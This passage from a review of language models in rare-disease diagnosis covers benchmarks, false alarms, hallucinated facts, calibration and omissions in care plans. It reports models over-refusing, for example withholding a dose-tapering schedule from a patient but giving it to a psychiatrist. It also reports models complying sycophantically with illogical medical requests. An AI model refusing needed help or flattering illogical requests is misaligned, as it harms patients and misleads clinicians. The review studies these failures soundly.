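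Critics have also argued that the study understates what the models can do. The researchers tested them without web search or optional reasoning settings, so Peter Attia MD calls the results "a baseline, not a ceiling". In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026), the general practitioner Susana Manso García praises the design but lists the lack of tools and the use of medical students as graders among the study's limitations. But she also notes that the vignettes are public, so the models may have seen them in training, which could have raised their scores.

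A study in *Science* found almost the opposite. An early version of OpenAI's o1 listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and ranked it first in 52%, according to epocrates. Peter Attia MD adds that on real emergency department records, the model's advantage over physicians was greatest at triage, when information was scarcest, which is where Rao and colleagues found LLMs weakest. But allenlimd objects in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that a model got full credit for naming the right diagnosis anywhere in a list of unlimited length. Because Rao and colleagues penalized every extra suggestion and the *Science* study penalized none, neither study shows how often a doctor would get a short list that includes the right disease.

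As with DeepRare, the set-up may matter as much as the model. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes a system that simulates a panel of clinical experts and works through a case step by step. It was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

Rao and colleagues also proposed a new measure, the PrIME-LLM score, which is meant to reward models that do well at every stage. It plots a model's accuracy in five areas (the four stages plus miscellaneous questions) on the five axes of a radar chart, then divides the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. With accuracies a₁ to a₅ in order around the chart, this works out as:

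PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) ÷ 5

The scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4, while plain accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Much of the scores' wider spread comes from multiplying accuracies together, since 0.81² is 0.66 and 0.90² is 0.81. The two measures rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

The score barely penalises a model for being much weaker in one area than in the others. A model with 85% accuracy in all five areas scores 0.72, while one with 100% in four areas and 25% in the fifth has the same average accuracy and scores 0.70. If the fifth area were differential diagnosis, most doctors would consider the second model much more dangerous, so a hospital comparing products should look at the five accuracies separately.

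### How the case is described

The same patient can get a different diagnosis depending on what the prompt includes. In *Understanding the Limitations of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, researchers added irrelevant sentences, or "red herrings", to medical cases, which made the models less accurate. By replacing these sentences with blank space, they found that the content caused the problem, not the extra length. Red herrings reduced accuracy more when they were scattered through the case than when they were in one place.

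Distracting findings are scattered through hospital notes. Many of the findings in the discharge summaries that Eiz AlDin and colleagues used probably had nothing to do with the rare disease. Pasting in the full history, which helped RaDaR so much, therefore also adds more misleading findings. It is probably still the better choice, because a shortened history may omit findings the model needs for the diagnosis.

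Models can also follow a familiar association even when facts in the prompt contradict it. *Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures* describes a vignette about a patient with a dry cough who takes an ACE inhibitor, a type of blood-pressure drug that often causes dry cough. The models attributed the cough to the drug, although the timeline in the prompt ruled that out. A single vignette can't show how common this error is, but avoiding it required no rare medical knowledge.

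An old diagnosis in the chart could have a similar effect. If a doctor asks how to treat the porphyria patient's irritable bowel syndrome, the model will probably just answer that question. It may be more likely to consider another diagnosis if the doctor lists the patient's findings and asks what could explain all of them.

People without medical training seem to find it especially hard to describe a case well. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports on a study in which volunteers using a chatbot identified the medical problem in a written scenario about 35% of the time, compared with more than 40% for volunteers using search engines or similar sources. The chatbots, which were leading models in late 2024, did much better when researchers gave them the scenarios directly. Doctors know better which details matter, so they probably lose less accuracy when they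 describe a case, but a rushed doctor typing two lines on a phone may do little better than a layperson.

### Answers that change between runs

LLMs usually choose each word partly at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different lists of diagnoses. If a model includes porphyria in 60% of its answers to the same question, a doctor who asks once has a 40% chance of not seeing it, and one who asks three times has a 6.4% chance (0.4³) of never seeing it.

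That calculation assumes that errors are random, but often they don't seem to be. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) reports that models tended to repeat their errors when researchers asked the same questions again. For example, they judged a risk by how frequent an outcome is and overlooked how severe it is. If a model systematically misses porphyria, a doctor who asks three times will get the same wrong answer each time and may mistake the agreement for confirmation.

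Rao and colleagues ran every vignette three times, and the models' overall scores barely changed. The diagnoses for individual patients may still have varied, because a model can miss one patient's disease on the first run and another's on the second and get the same total.

An LLM's reasoning may be less stable than its answers. In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Patel (2026) analysed 750 explanations that five LLMs wrote for 50 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using three kinds of prompt. Patel converted each explanation into a diagram of linked findings and diagnoses, and looked for "illness scripts", the stable patterns that experienced doctors are thought to use to recognise a disease. The paper's title describes the result as "competence without consistency". LLMs reach 60% to 70% accuracy on benchmarks of this kind, but that doesn't mean their reasoning is dependable.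 Doctors should therefore be careful about trusting an answer just because its explanation reads well.

### Suggesting a rare disease the patient does not have

Researchers have studied this error much less. Nearly all the tests of rare-disease diagnosis described earlier used only patients who had a rare disease, so they couldn't measure how often a model suggests one for patients without a rare disease. A model could do well on these tests without considering common illnesses. Developers who tune their systems to them may be increasing false alarms without noticing.

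Bayes' rule shows why false alarms are hard to avoid. It uses sensitivity, specificity and prevalence to calculate the probability that a patient has a disease after a positive result, which can be a model's suggestion of that disease. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease for whom the model suggests it, specificity is the share of patients without the disease for whom it doesn't, and prevalence is the share of all patients who have the disease.

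share of suggestions that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Take a hypothetical model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which would be very good for most of the systems above. The table shows what happens if doctors use it on a million patients in two settings:

| | Disease affects 1 in 10,000 | Disease affects 1 in 20 |
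|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 50,000 |
| Correct suggestions | 90 | 45,000 |
| False suggestions | 49,995 | 47,500 |
| Share of suggestions that are right | 0.2% | 49% |

The first column is like a family practice, and the second is like a specialist clinic that sees likely cases referred by other doctors. The model performs equally well in both, but in the family practice it would wrongly suggest the disease to more than 500 patients for every patient who has it.

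Multiplying the odds is a quicker way to do the calculation. The suggestion makes the odds of disease 18 times higher (90% ÷ 5%), whatever they were before. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the patient's chance of having the disease rises to about 1 in 560. That could well justify a cheap urine test for a dangerous disease like porphyria, but it would hardly justify a liver biopsy.

A doctor should start from the disease's prevalence among similar patients. A woman having her fourth attack of unexplained pain is more likely to have porphyria than a random member of the public, so the starting figure for her should be higher. But if the model suggested porphyria because of her dark urine, the doctor shouldn't also use the urine to raise the starting figure, because that would count the same clue twice.

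Real models also choose among thousands of diseases, which gives them thousands of chances to be wrong. Suppose a model could name any of 7,000 rare diseases and wrongly suggested each one for only 1 in 1,000 patients without it, a specificity of 99.9%. It would still average about seven false suggestions per patient.

*Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* counts wrong suggestions, a figure that is rarely reported. On 392 published cases, Llama 2, Bard and GPT-4 produced 823 correct diagnoses and 10,875 incorrect ones, or about 13 wrong for each right one. Most of the wrong ones result from the format, since a list of ten has nine wrong entries even when it includes the right diagnosis. Doctors' own lists contain wrong entries too.

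Older models were bad at allowing for prevalence, which a doctor might hope the model has already done. *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2024) tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B on the records of 660 hospital patients, some of whom had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. In one method, the researchers asked whether the patient had the condition and read off the probability that the model assigned to "yes". It always fell between 32.3% and 33.7%, however ill the patient was. In another, they asked the model for a percentage. On average, neither method was better than chance at separating patients with a condition from those without it, and the estimates got worse as the conditions got less common. Newer models may well do better, but the study didn't test rare conditions, which would be harder.

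False suggestions can lead to delay and to needless tests and treatment. Science News reports that ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, names wrong diagnoses and unnecessary tests or treatments as dangers of chatbots in its list of health technology hazards for 2026. How often this happens with rare diseases is unknown, because the studies above scored answers and didn't follow patients.

The ways a wrong suggestion of a rare disease could harm patients are fairly clear. Scans and biopsies carry risks, and a genetic test may find a variant that nobody can interpret, which leads to more tests. A patient wrongly diagnosed with an autoimmune disease might receive drugs that suppress the immune system and then catch a serious infection. A wrong diagnosis of porphyria would do less obvious damage, because doctors would avoid giving the patient many ordinary medicines that she could safely take. Her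 actual illness would also go untreated. Each unnecessary referral would lengthen the wait for patients who do have a rare disease.

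## Invented facts and unjustified confidence

When an LLM suggests the wrong disease, the doctor can look it up. Hallucinations, such as an invented finding, gene, dose or reference, are harder to catch. Suppose the doctor treating the woman with porphyria asks which seizure drugs she can take, and the answer cites a nonexistent guideline that approves small doses of phenytoin. A porphyria specialist would notice the error because phenytoin is well known to be dangerous in this disease, but a doctor who has never seen a case may miss it, having no experience to check it against and seeing nothing to distinguish it from the correct sentences around it.

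### Where the inventions come from

An LLM can always generate a likely next word, even on a subject its training text barely covered, so missing knowledge doesn't show up as a gap in the answer. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* links this behavior to training that rewards fluent answers more than declining to answer when appropriate.

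Exam scoring illustrates the incentive to guess. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses c points. A model with probability p of being right gains p − c(1 − p) points on average by answering, so answering raises its expected score when p > c ÷ (1 + c). With no penalty, any guess that might be right is worth making. With a 3-point penalty, a guess is worth making only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. For a high-risk patient, the harm from a wrong dose can be far more than three times the benefit of a correct one.

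A mathematical proof also gives reason to expect false statements about rare diseases. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* cites a proof by Kalai and Vempala that a model which matches the statistics of its training text must produce some falsehoods. The minimum rate of falsehoods depends roughly on the share of facts that appear only once in that text, and much of what doctors know about the rarest diseases comes from a single case report. The proof covers a model straight after its basic training, and developers can still teach it to decline to answer.

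When a model lacks the right answer, it often gives a familiar one. *Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization* reports that LLMs such as GPT-3.5 tended to name heavily cited cancer genes, such as BRCA1 and TP53, when asked which genes might explain a patient's findings. By contrast, *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization* reports that LLMs ranked candidate genes at least as well as purpose-built tools. Ranking candidates probably leaves less room for invention than naming genes from memory.

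Language models can also make errors when they have the relevant knowledge. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* reports that tools like GPT-4 consistently complied with illogical medical requests, although they had the information needed to object.

### What six models recalled about rare diseases

Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic assessment of large language models’ knowledge of rare diseases*, asked six LLMs for the main findings and causal genes of all 10,892 conditions in the Orphanet catalogue. The journal issue is from January 2026, but the models are older: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four open models. The researchers converted the answers to phenotype terms and compared them with expert-curated databases, using the Jaccard index:

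Jaccard index = (findings on both lists) ÷ (findings on either list)

If the database and the model each list 20 findings and 4 of them match, the index is 4 ÷ 36, or 0.11. No model's median was much higher. Claude's was 0.11 when the researchers counted only findings that Orphanet marks as frequent, and every model's was below 0.10 on the full lists.

The index is strict, because it gives no credit for "seizures" where the database has "focal seizures". On a measure that credits related terms, the two commercial models scored about 0.55 out of 1 and the open ones about 0.40. The models did better on genes. Claude's median recall of the catalogued genes was 64% and GPT-4o's was 61%, but every model also added genes that the databases don't list. Genes are probably easier to learn because each has one standard symbol, while doctors describe the same finding in many different words.

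Some of the additions were true. The researchers checked 130 findings from the commercial models in body systems that Orphanet doesn't mention for the disease. Published reports supported 42% of them, another database listed 27%, and 31% were invalid. The researchers had expected hallucinations to be especially common in this group, so the 31% isn't an estimate of the error rate across all the models' answers.

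The models did no worse on the rarest diseases than on the less rare ones, which seems to count against the idea that they fail because too little text exists about rare diseases. But Orphanet lists findings for only 4,281 of its conditions, so the comparison could not cover many of the most obscure ones.

Groza and colleagues conclude that these LLMs are too imprecise to replace curated databases but could suggest entries for experts to check. They would give more weight to a suggestion that several models make independently. Relying on agreement between models is reasonable for a curator who will then look for evidence, but riskier for a doctor, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

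### Invented references and drug facts

*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 on 10 March 2026. Seifi and Seyfi switched off web search, told the models not to fabricate, and asked for recent papers on ten topics in neurological intensive care. Of the 300 references, 85 (28%) did not exist and another 80 had errors such as a wrong author or year. The share that did not exist was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4.

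A missing DOI or PubMed number, the standard identifiers for a paper, is a weak sign that a reference is fabricated. The study's percentages imply that 45% of references without an identifier were fabricated, compared with 20% of those with one. Checking that the identifier works is a much better test, because only 3 of the 85 fabricated references had a working one. Tools that search for their sources, such as DeepRare, should fabricate fewer references.

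Invented drug facts are more dangerous, since a doctor may act on one without checking it. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, an LLM without added drug information hallucinated on 42 of 213 prescriptions (19.7%). It gave wrong dosing advice for 19, made up drug interactions for 16 and stated false uses for 7. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 and three other models on Indian prescriptions, and all four invented active ingredients. The prescriptions don't include generic names, so the models had to supply them from memory.

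Other errors are harder to classify. *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology* reports that GPT-5 seldom invented drugs or references but sometimes departed from accepted practice. It repeatedly suggested 4 mg of zoledronic acid, a bone-strengthening drug, every six months for three years, which the paper describes as an osteoporosis schedule with no recognised place in cancer care. Three of the four experts called the suggestion incorrect, and the fourth called it a hallucination. However, trials in early breast cancer have used exactly that schedule, so the advice may have been sound for some patients. If specialists can't settle this for a common drug, a generalist has little chance of judging similar advice about an unfamiliar disease.

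### Why readers miss them

Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can spot a single false detail in a medical answer (*MedFabric*). GPT-4o altered one detail in each of several hundred correct answers, for example by changing a number, or "with" to "without". Three annotators with biomedical training then judged 120 pairs of true and altered answers, with a retrieved passage as evidence. Their majority verdict scored 53.3% on a measure where guessing gives about 50%.

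The paper calls these readers "expert clinicians", but it also lists the lack of licensed clinicians as a limitation. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by keeping only alterations that had fooled an LLM. About 14% of the sampled alterations turned out not to be clear errors. Doctors would probably do better within their own specialty, but most doctors who meet a rare disease are working outside theirs.

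LLMs weren't much better at the task. Without evidence, GPT-4o scored 60.2% and a small reasoning model 51.6%. The correct passage raised scores to as high as 91%, but a wrong passage lowered them to about 35%, worse than with no passage. A doctor who checks an answer against a source on a related but different disease could be misled in the same way.

Changed negations, which can turn "not safe in porphyria" into "safe in porphyria," were the hardest to catch. One detector found 59% of them, compared with 77% of changed numbers.

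### False details planted in a case

Errors can also start in the prompt, for example when a note contains a mistyped test name. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 vignettes that each contained one invented test, sign or condition. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives "serum neurostatin" and "cardiac spiral sign" as examples. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) later ran a similar test on GPT-5.

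| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six LLMs | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 8% |

With an ordinary prompt, the six models' error rates ranged from 50% to 82%. Removing the randomness from their choice of words made no significant difference, so asking again would probably not expose the error. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without a warning and much better with one, which suggests it could often recognise an invented detail but didn't check for one unless warned.

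A model that has been warned about fake terms might also dismiss a real rare disease, such as a syndrome that researchers described last year. These rates don't measure that error.

Language models can accept invented advice as easily as invented terms. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study in which researchers added one false recommendation to real hospital discharge notes. In one note, the false advice for patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus was to drink cold milk, and several of the nine models accepted it. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, says how a claim is written affects these models' responses more than whether it is correct.

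LLMs can also introduce false details into medical records. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 450 notes that an LLM had written from consultation transcripts. They found that 191 sentences, or 1.47% of the total, had no basis in the transcripts. Of these, 84 could have changed the patient's diagnosis or care if left uncorrected, which is almost one for every five notes. Doctors make mistakes in their own notes too, and the paper cites estimates of at least one error and four omissions per note.

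Systems that gather patient information themselves can also invent it. OpenManus, an agent system that works through simulated cases, made up patient statements or measurements in 97% of one set of scenarios, according to *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*. A filter blocked most of the invented details, but the rest affected the diagnosis in 70% of scenarios.

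Some false details are impossible to recognise from the text alone. In *MedDialBench* (2026), a simulated patient had neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a rare and dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs that causes fever, rigidity and confusion. The patient made up a headache and a sore neck, and four of five models diagnosed meningitis. Many doctors would probably have done the same. The mistake could still be deadly, because the patient might keep taking the drug that caused the illness.

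Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher in Gothenburg, went further and invented a disease, "bixonimania", a discolouration around the eyes supposedly linked to screens. She described it in blog posts and in fake papers that thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that chatbots suggested bixonimania only after working through more likely conditions. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) names ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot among the chatbots that did so. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers also cited the fake papers in a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted their article.

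A doctor who has ruled out the common conditions is likely to reach such a suggestion. These suggestions are hard to filter out because many real ultra-rare diseases also have only a few pages written about them.

### Calibration

Hallucinations would do less damage if models gave them low confidence. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right, so a well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and states 90% confidence every time:

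| | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common diseases | 950 | 874 | 92% |
| Rare diseases | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 894 | 89% |

The model looks almost perfectly calibrated overall, but when it is 90% confident about a patient with a rare disease, it is right only 40% of the time. Developers should therefore report calibration for rare diseases separately.

Well-calibrated probabilities aren't necessarily useful. If a third of patients have a condition, a model that gives every patient a 33% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't distinguish patients who have the condition from those who don't. Gao and colleagues got nearly constant probabilities from older models, and these also did little to distinguish between patients.

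### Questions with no right answer

A more direct test is to ask a question that the model should not answer. Ordinary exams can't measure whether a model holds back when it should, because a lucky guess scores the same as knowledge. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026) removed the correct option from medical exam questions and counted it as a failure if a model picked one of the remaining options. The study tested five leading LLMs this way, and also on open-ended health questions where the safer response was to ask for more information, refer the patient or decline.

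In *MHB*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took real case reports and wrote questions about information the reports didn't contain. One question was about a tumour's "CRHI", an index that doesn't exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 32% of the grading criteria, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 35%, GPT-4.1 failed 53% and Qwen3 failed 62%. In a second test, built from conversations with misleading content, failure rates ranged from 17% for Claude to 79% for Llama 4 Scout.

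These figures are shares of criteria failed, and one answer could fail several. The ranking of models is also open to doubt because Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models tested, helped write the test, and DeepSeek-R1 graded all the answers, including its own, though physicians checked the questions and criteria.

Some failures matter more than others. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontic questions to five LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o. Forty-five of the questions mentioned something that doesn't exist, such as an invented type of bracket. About 90% of the 500 answers contained something unsupported, most often a reference that the researchers' software couldn't verify. Only 65 answers (13%) contained what the researchers defined as an error that could have changed treatment. Nearly all 65 must have been answers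 to the questions about nonexistent things, so the rate for those questions could be as high as 29%.

The models' overall hallucination rates ranged from 73% to 100%, but their rates of serious errors ranged only from 10% to 16%. A hospital that picks the model with the lowest hallucination rate may therefore gain very little safety. Different models also tended to make serious errors on the same questions. This overlap is partly due to the scoring rules, but it is another reason not to rely on a second model as a check.

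### Visible reasoning and newer models

Many LLMs now display their reasoning, which probably helps doctors catch invented facts about the patient. If the reasoning mentions a rash, the doctor can check whether the patient has one. Displayed reasoning helps much less with false statements about the disease, because the doctor is no better able to judge them there than in the answer.

*A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* argues that the reasoning a model displays can be a plausible explanation written after the answer, and that a clinician can't distinguish this from the reasoning that produced the answer. None of these studies measured whether doctors catch more errors when they see the reasoning. Extra steps can also add errors. When Asgari and colleagues had their LLM extract the facts from each transcript before writing the note,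 the 25 notes contained 25 serious hallucinations, compared with 4 under a structured prompt without that step.

Newer models do not reliably invent fewer facts. AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5* reports that GPT-5 described at least one nonexistent finding in 60% of imaging exams, up from 46.8% for GPT-4V, although it was better at identifying anatomy. ChatGPT may now fabricate fewer references. An earlier analysis cited by Allaf and Ozcan found that 47% of its medical references were fabricated. The figure for GPT-5.3 in March 2026 was 27%, but the topics and prompts were different.

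Today's leading models are newer still and may do better. GPT-5's drop from 65% to 8% after a warning is the most encouraging result, because developers can change a model's default behaviour more easily than they can supply knowledge that nobody has written down.

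## Care plans that leave out a necessary step

A care plan can injure a patient by leaving out a test, drug or warning the patient needs, even if it contains no invented facts. The most detailed evidence on omissions comes from NOHARM, the benchmark built from 100 real consultations. Wu and colleagues released the first version in December 2025 and a heavily revised one in July 2026, which tested newer models and used a different main score. In the July version, omissions made up more than 80% of the errors that could cause severe harm.

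### How NOHARM scores a plan

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a specialist answers a primary-care doctor's question without seeing the patient. The researchers chose ten cases from each of ten specialties, including cardiology, neurology and infectious diseases. They also made 1,000 variants by changing details that shouldn't affect the right plan.

The researchers listed the possible actions by asking eight LLMs for good and bad recommendations, merging duplicates and checking the rest by hand. This left 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians rated each action, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

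The raters used a scale from 1 to 9, adapted from a standard method for judging whether a treatment's benefits outweigh its harms. Ratings of 7 to 9 mean that the patient should get the action, 1 to 3 that the patient shouldn't, and 4 to 6 that the balance is uncertain. The two ends of the scale also record how badly a wrong choice could hurt the patient, using the World Health Organization's definitions:

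- **Mild** harm is minimal or short-lived and needs little or no treatment.
- **Moderate** harm needs treatment or a longer hospital stay, or has lasting effects.
- **Severe** harm needs a life-saving or other major intervention, shortens the patient's life or causes major permanent damage.

An error counts as severe only if all three raters call it severe. Otherwise it drops to moderate or lower.

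One case shows how this works. ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, the research group's public repository, includes a sample answer about a patient who had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer immunotherapy. The answer refers the patient urgently to an allergist and holds the next dose until the allergist agrees to it. The ratings below are invented, and so are the last two actions:

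| Possible action | Ratings | If the plan includes it | If the plan leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the next dose until an allergist agrees | 9, 9, 9 | Correct | Severe error of omission |
| Refer urgently to an allergist | 9, 9, 8 | Correct | Moderate error of omission |
| Test for food allergies | 4, 5, 5 | Uncertain | No error |
| Give the next dose on schedule | 1, 1, 1 | Severe error of commission | No error |

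Suppose a model's plan recommends the referral but never mentions the next dose. Every sentence in the plan is correct, but the infusion clinic has already booked the patient, who will get the drug unless someone cancels. The omission can cause the same injury as advice to give the dose on schedule.

The main score in the July version combines precision, the share of a plan's recommendations that are appropriate, with recall, the share of appropriate actions that the plan includes. More serious errors count for more, with weights of 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. The two shares are then combined into an F1 score:

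F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In a simplified version of the calculation, the plan that includes the referral but omits the next dose has a precision of 100%. Its recall is 8 ÷ (8 + 24), or 25%, and its F1 score is 40%. Without the weights, its recall would be 50% and its F1 score 67%.

### Results from July 2026

Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent LLMs and four clinical tools that search for documents before answering. Depending on the system, a doctor who followed the plan exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Recall was lower than precision for nearly every model, which is another sign that the models leave out necessary steps more often than they recommend wrong ones.

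The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) names them as AMBOSS LiSA, OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health. AMBOSS LiSA came first, with an F1 score of 86.15% and potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases. AMBOSS advertises LiSA's first place, but Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in severe errors among the four tools.

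In October, Phull (2026) reported in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* that Doximity Ask had outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. In November, Medscape reported a score of 88.6% for its Clarus model, the highest so far.

Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes another comparison, a *Nature Medicine* paper in which general models such as Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert on popular medical benchmarks. OpenEvidence objected that LLMs had already seen the questions and that one of the benchmarks largely rewards style.

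The first objection applies less to NOHARM, because Wu and colleagues keep part of the test private. They trained two models on the public cases to see what cheating would look like. Both models got nearly perfect scores on the public cases but not on the private ones, and no other system in the study showed that pattern. NOHARM also scores plans for real patients, which are closer to what a doctor needs than answers to exam questions. This evidence gives doctors some reason to prefer the clinical tools for advice on a patient's care.

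Doctors may get worse answers than the published scores suggest. The researchers ran the main test through direct software connections, but they also typed some cases into several products by hand. The hand-typed cases scored lower wherever both results were available, although the two tests were run on different dates. All the models also did worse on the variants of the cases, even though the right plan hadn't changed.

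### Comparison with doing nothing

The December version also expressed the results as a number needed to harm. This is the average number of cases in which a doctor would have to follow a system's advice for one case to have potential for severe harm:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ share of cases with at least one severe error

Applied to the July results, it gives:

| Advice followed | Cases with potential for severe harm | Number needed to harm |
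|---|---|---|
| Best system | 2.9% | 34 |
| Worst system | 24.6% | 4 |
| Do nothing | 37% | 3 |

The last row shows an imaginary adviser that never recommends anything. In the December version, it reassured every patient without ordering tests or treatment, and it had more potential for harm than any of the LLMs. It makes hardly any errors of commission, but it leaves out every step a patient needs. Most of these patients probably needed something, since their doctors had found their cases puzzling enough to ask a specialist. Doing nothing would look much better in an ordinary clinic, where many complaints clear up by themselves.

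The number needed to harm is easy to misread because researchers running drug trials calculate it after subtracting the rate of harm among patients who didn't get the drug. If we make the same comparison with doing nothing, even the worst system has 12.4 percentage points fewer cases with potential for severe harm, or about one fewer in every eight. Most of the harm counted against the models comes from an illness that nobody investigates or treats, and there would be more of it if no advice were followed.

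A more useful comparison is with the plan the doctor would have made alone, since no doctor would do nothing for all 100 patients. In the December version, ten internal medicine physicians worked through 30 of the cases with search engines and reference works but no AI. They scored lower than the best LLM on safety and lower than the average LLM on completeness. The group was small, and the researchers had picked the cases according to how well LLMs did on them. But the result fits the July version's randomised study of 101 physicians, in which access to AI improved their plans.

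### Which steps go missing

A study of cancer care suggests that the balance between omissions and other errors depends on the task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 LLMs on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat that is rare in most of the world but common in southern China. The models saw only what doctors knew at each stage of care. The researchers then checked each answer against a list of requirements for that patient. Across all the models, these are the shares of required decisions that were missing or wrong:

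| Stage of care | Missing | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First tests | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosis | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Staging | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Treatment | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Side effects | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | 30.4% | 1.0% |

Staging means classifying how far a cancer has spread. A model asked for a stage nearly always gives one, so its failures are wrong answers. A list of tests has no obvious end, so a model can stop too early even if everything it lists is correct. NOHARM requires whole management plans, so its high share of omissions probably wouldn't apply to narrower questions.

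Overall, omissions outnumbered errors for 29 of the 30 models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 7.1% omissions and 7.4% errors. GPT-5.1 had the fewest omissions (5.2%), and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a small medical model, had the most (42.5%).

When planning the first tests, models often proposed a biopsy and scans but left out hepatitis B screening, organ function tests, or hearing and dental checks. The missing steps are often the ones that would identify a high-risk patient. Chemotherapy can reactivate a dormant hepatitis B infection and cause liver failure, and cisplatin, a standard drug for this cancer, can damage hearing and the kidneys.

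### Why omissions are hard to notice

A doctor can check a drug or test that the model named by looking it up, but can only find an omission by thinking of the missing step independently. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reviewer who only asks whether each proposed test is correct will easily miss the tests that were left out. A doctor who has never treated porphyria has no mental list to compare with the plan, and so is likely to overlook the same steps as the model.

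Automated graders can miss omissions too. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 60 scenarios in which caution could lead a model to withhold something the patient needs. Claude Opus 4.6, using a detailed evaluation, found some harm from omission in 551 answers. Gemini 3 Flash, using a simpler evaluation, gave 477 of those answers (86.6%) a score of zero for such harm.

Carelessness alone doesn't explain the simpler grader's misjudgement. Two physicians used its scoring rules on 100 answers and agreed with the grader about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. The rules gave a low harm score to any refusal that directed the person to usable help, so a better grader following them would have made the same misjudgement. The detailed evaluation is open to doubt too, because Claude was also one of the models it graded.

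The same study suggests that doctors and patients may receive different plans. In one scenario, a patient has taken alprazolam, an anti-anxiety drug, for three years and has ten days of pills left. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. In all five attempts, Claude refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, although it warned about stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a prescription. When a psychiatrist asked the question, it gave a schedule all five times.

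All five models that Gringras could compare left out more when a patient asked than when a doctor did. The two versions also differed in wording, so the exact cause is unclear. Still, a doctor who pastes in a patient's own message should probably add that a doctor is asking.

### Completeness and needless care

Asking a model for more complete plans will also lead it to recommend more things the patient doesn't need. In the December version, Wu and colleagues scored plans on completeness and restraint. Completeness was based on whether a plan included the actions whose omission could cause moderate or severe harm. Restraint was the share of a plan's recommendations that were clearly appropriate, as opposed to uncertain. Models that scored higher on restraint tended to score lower on completeness.

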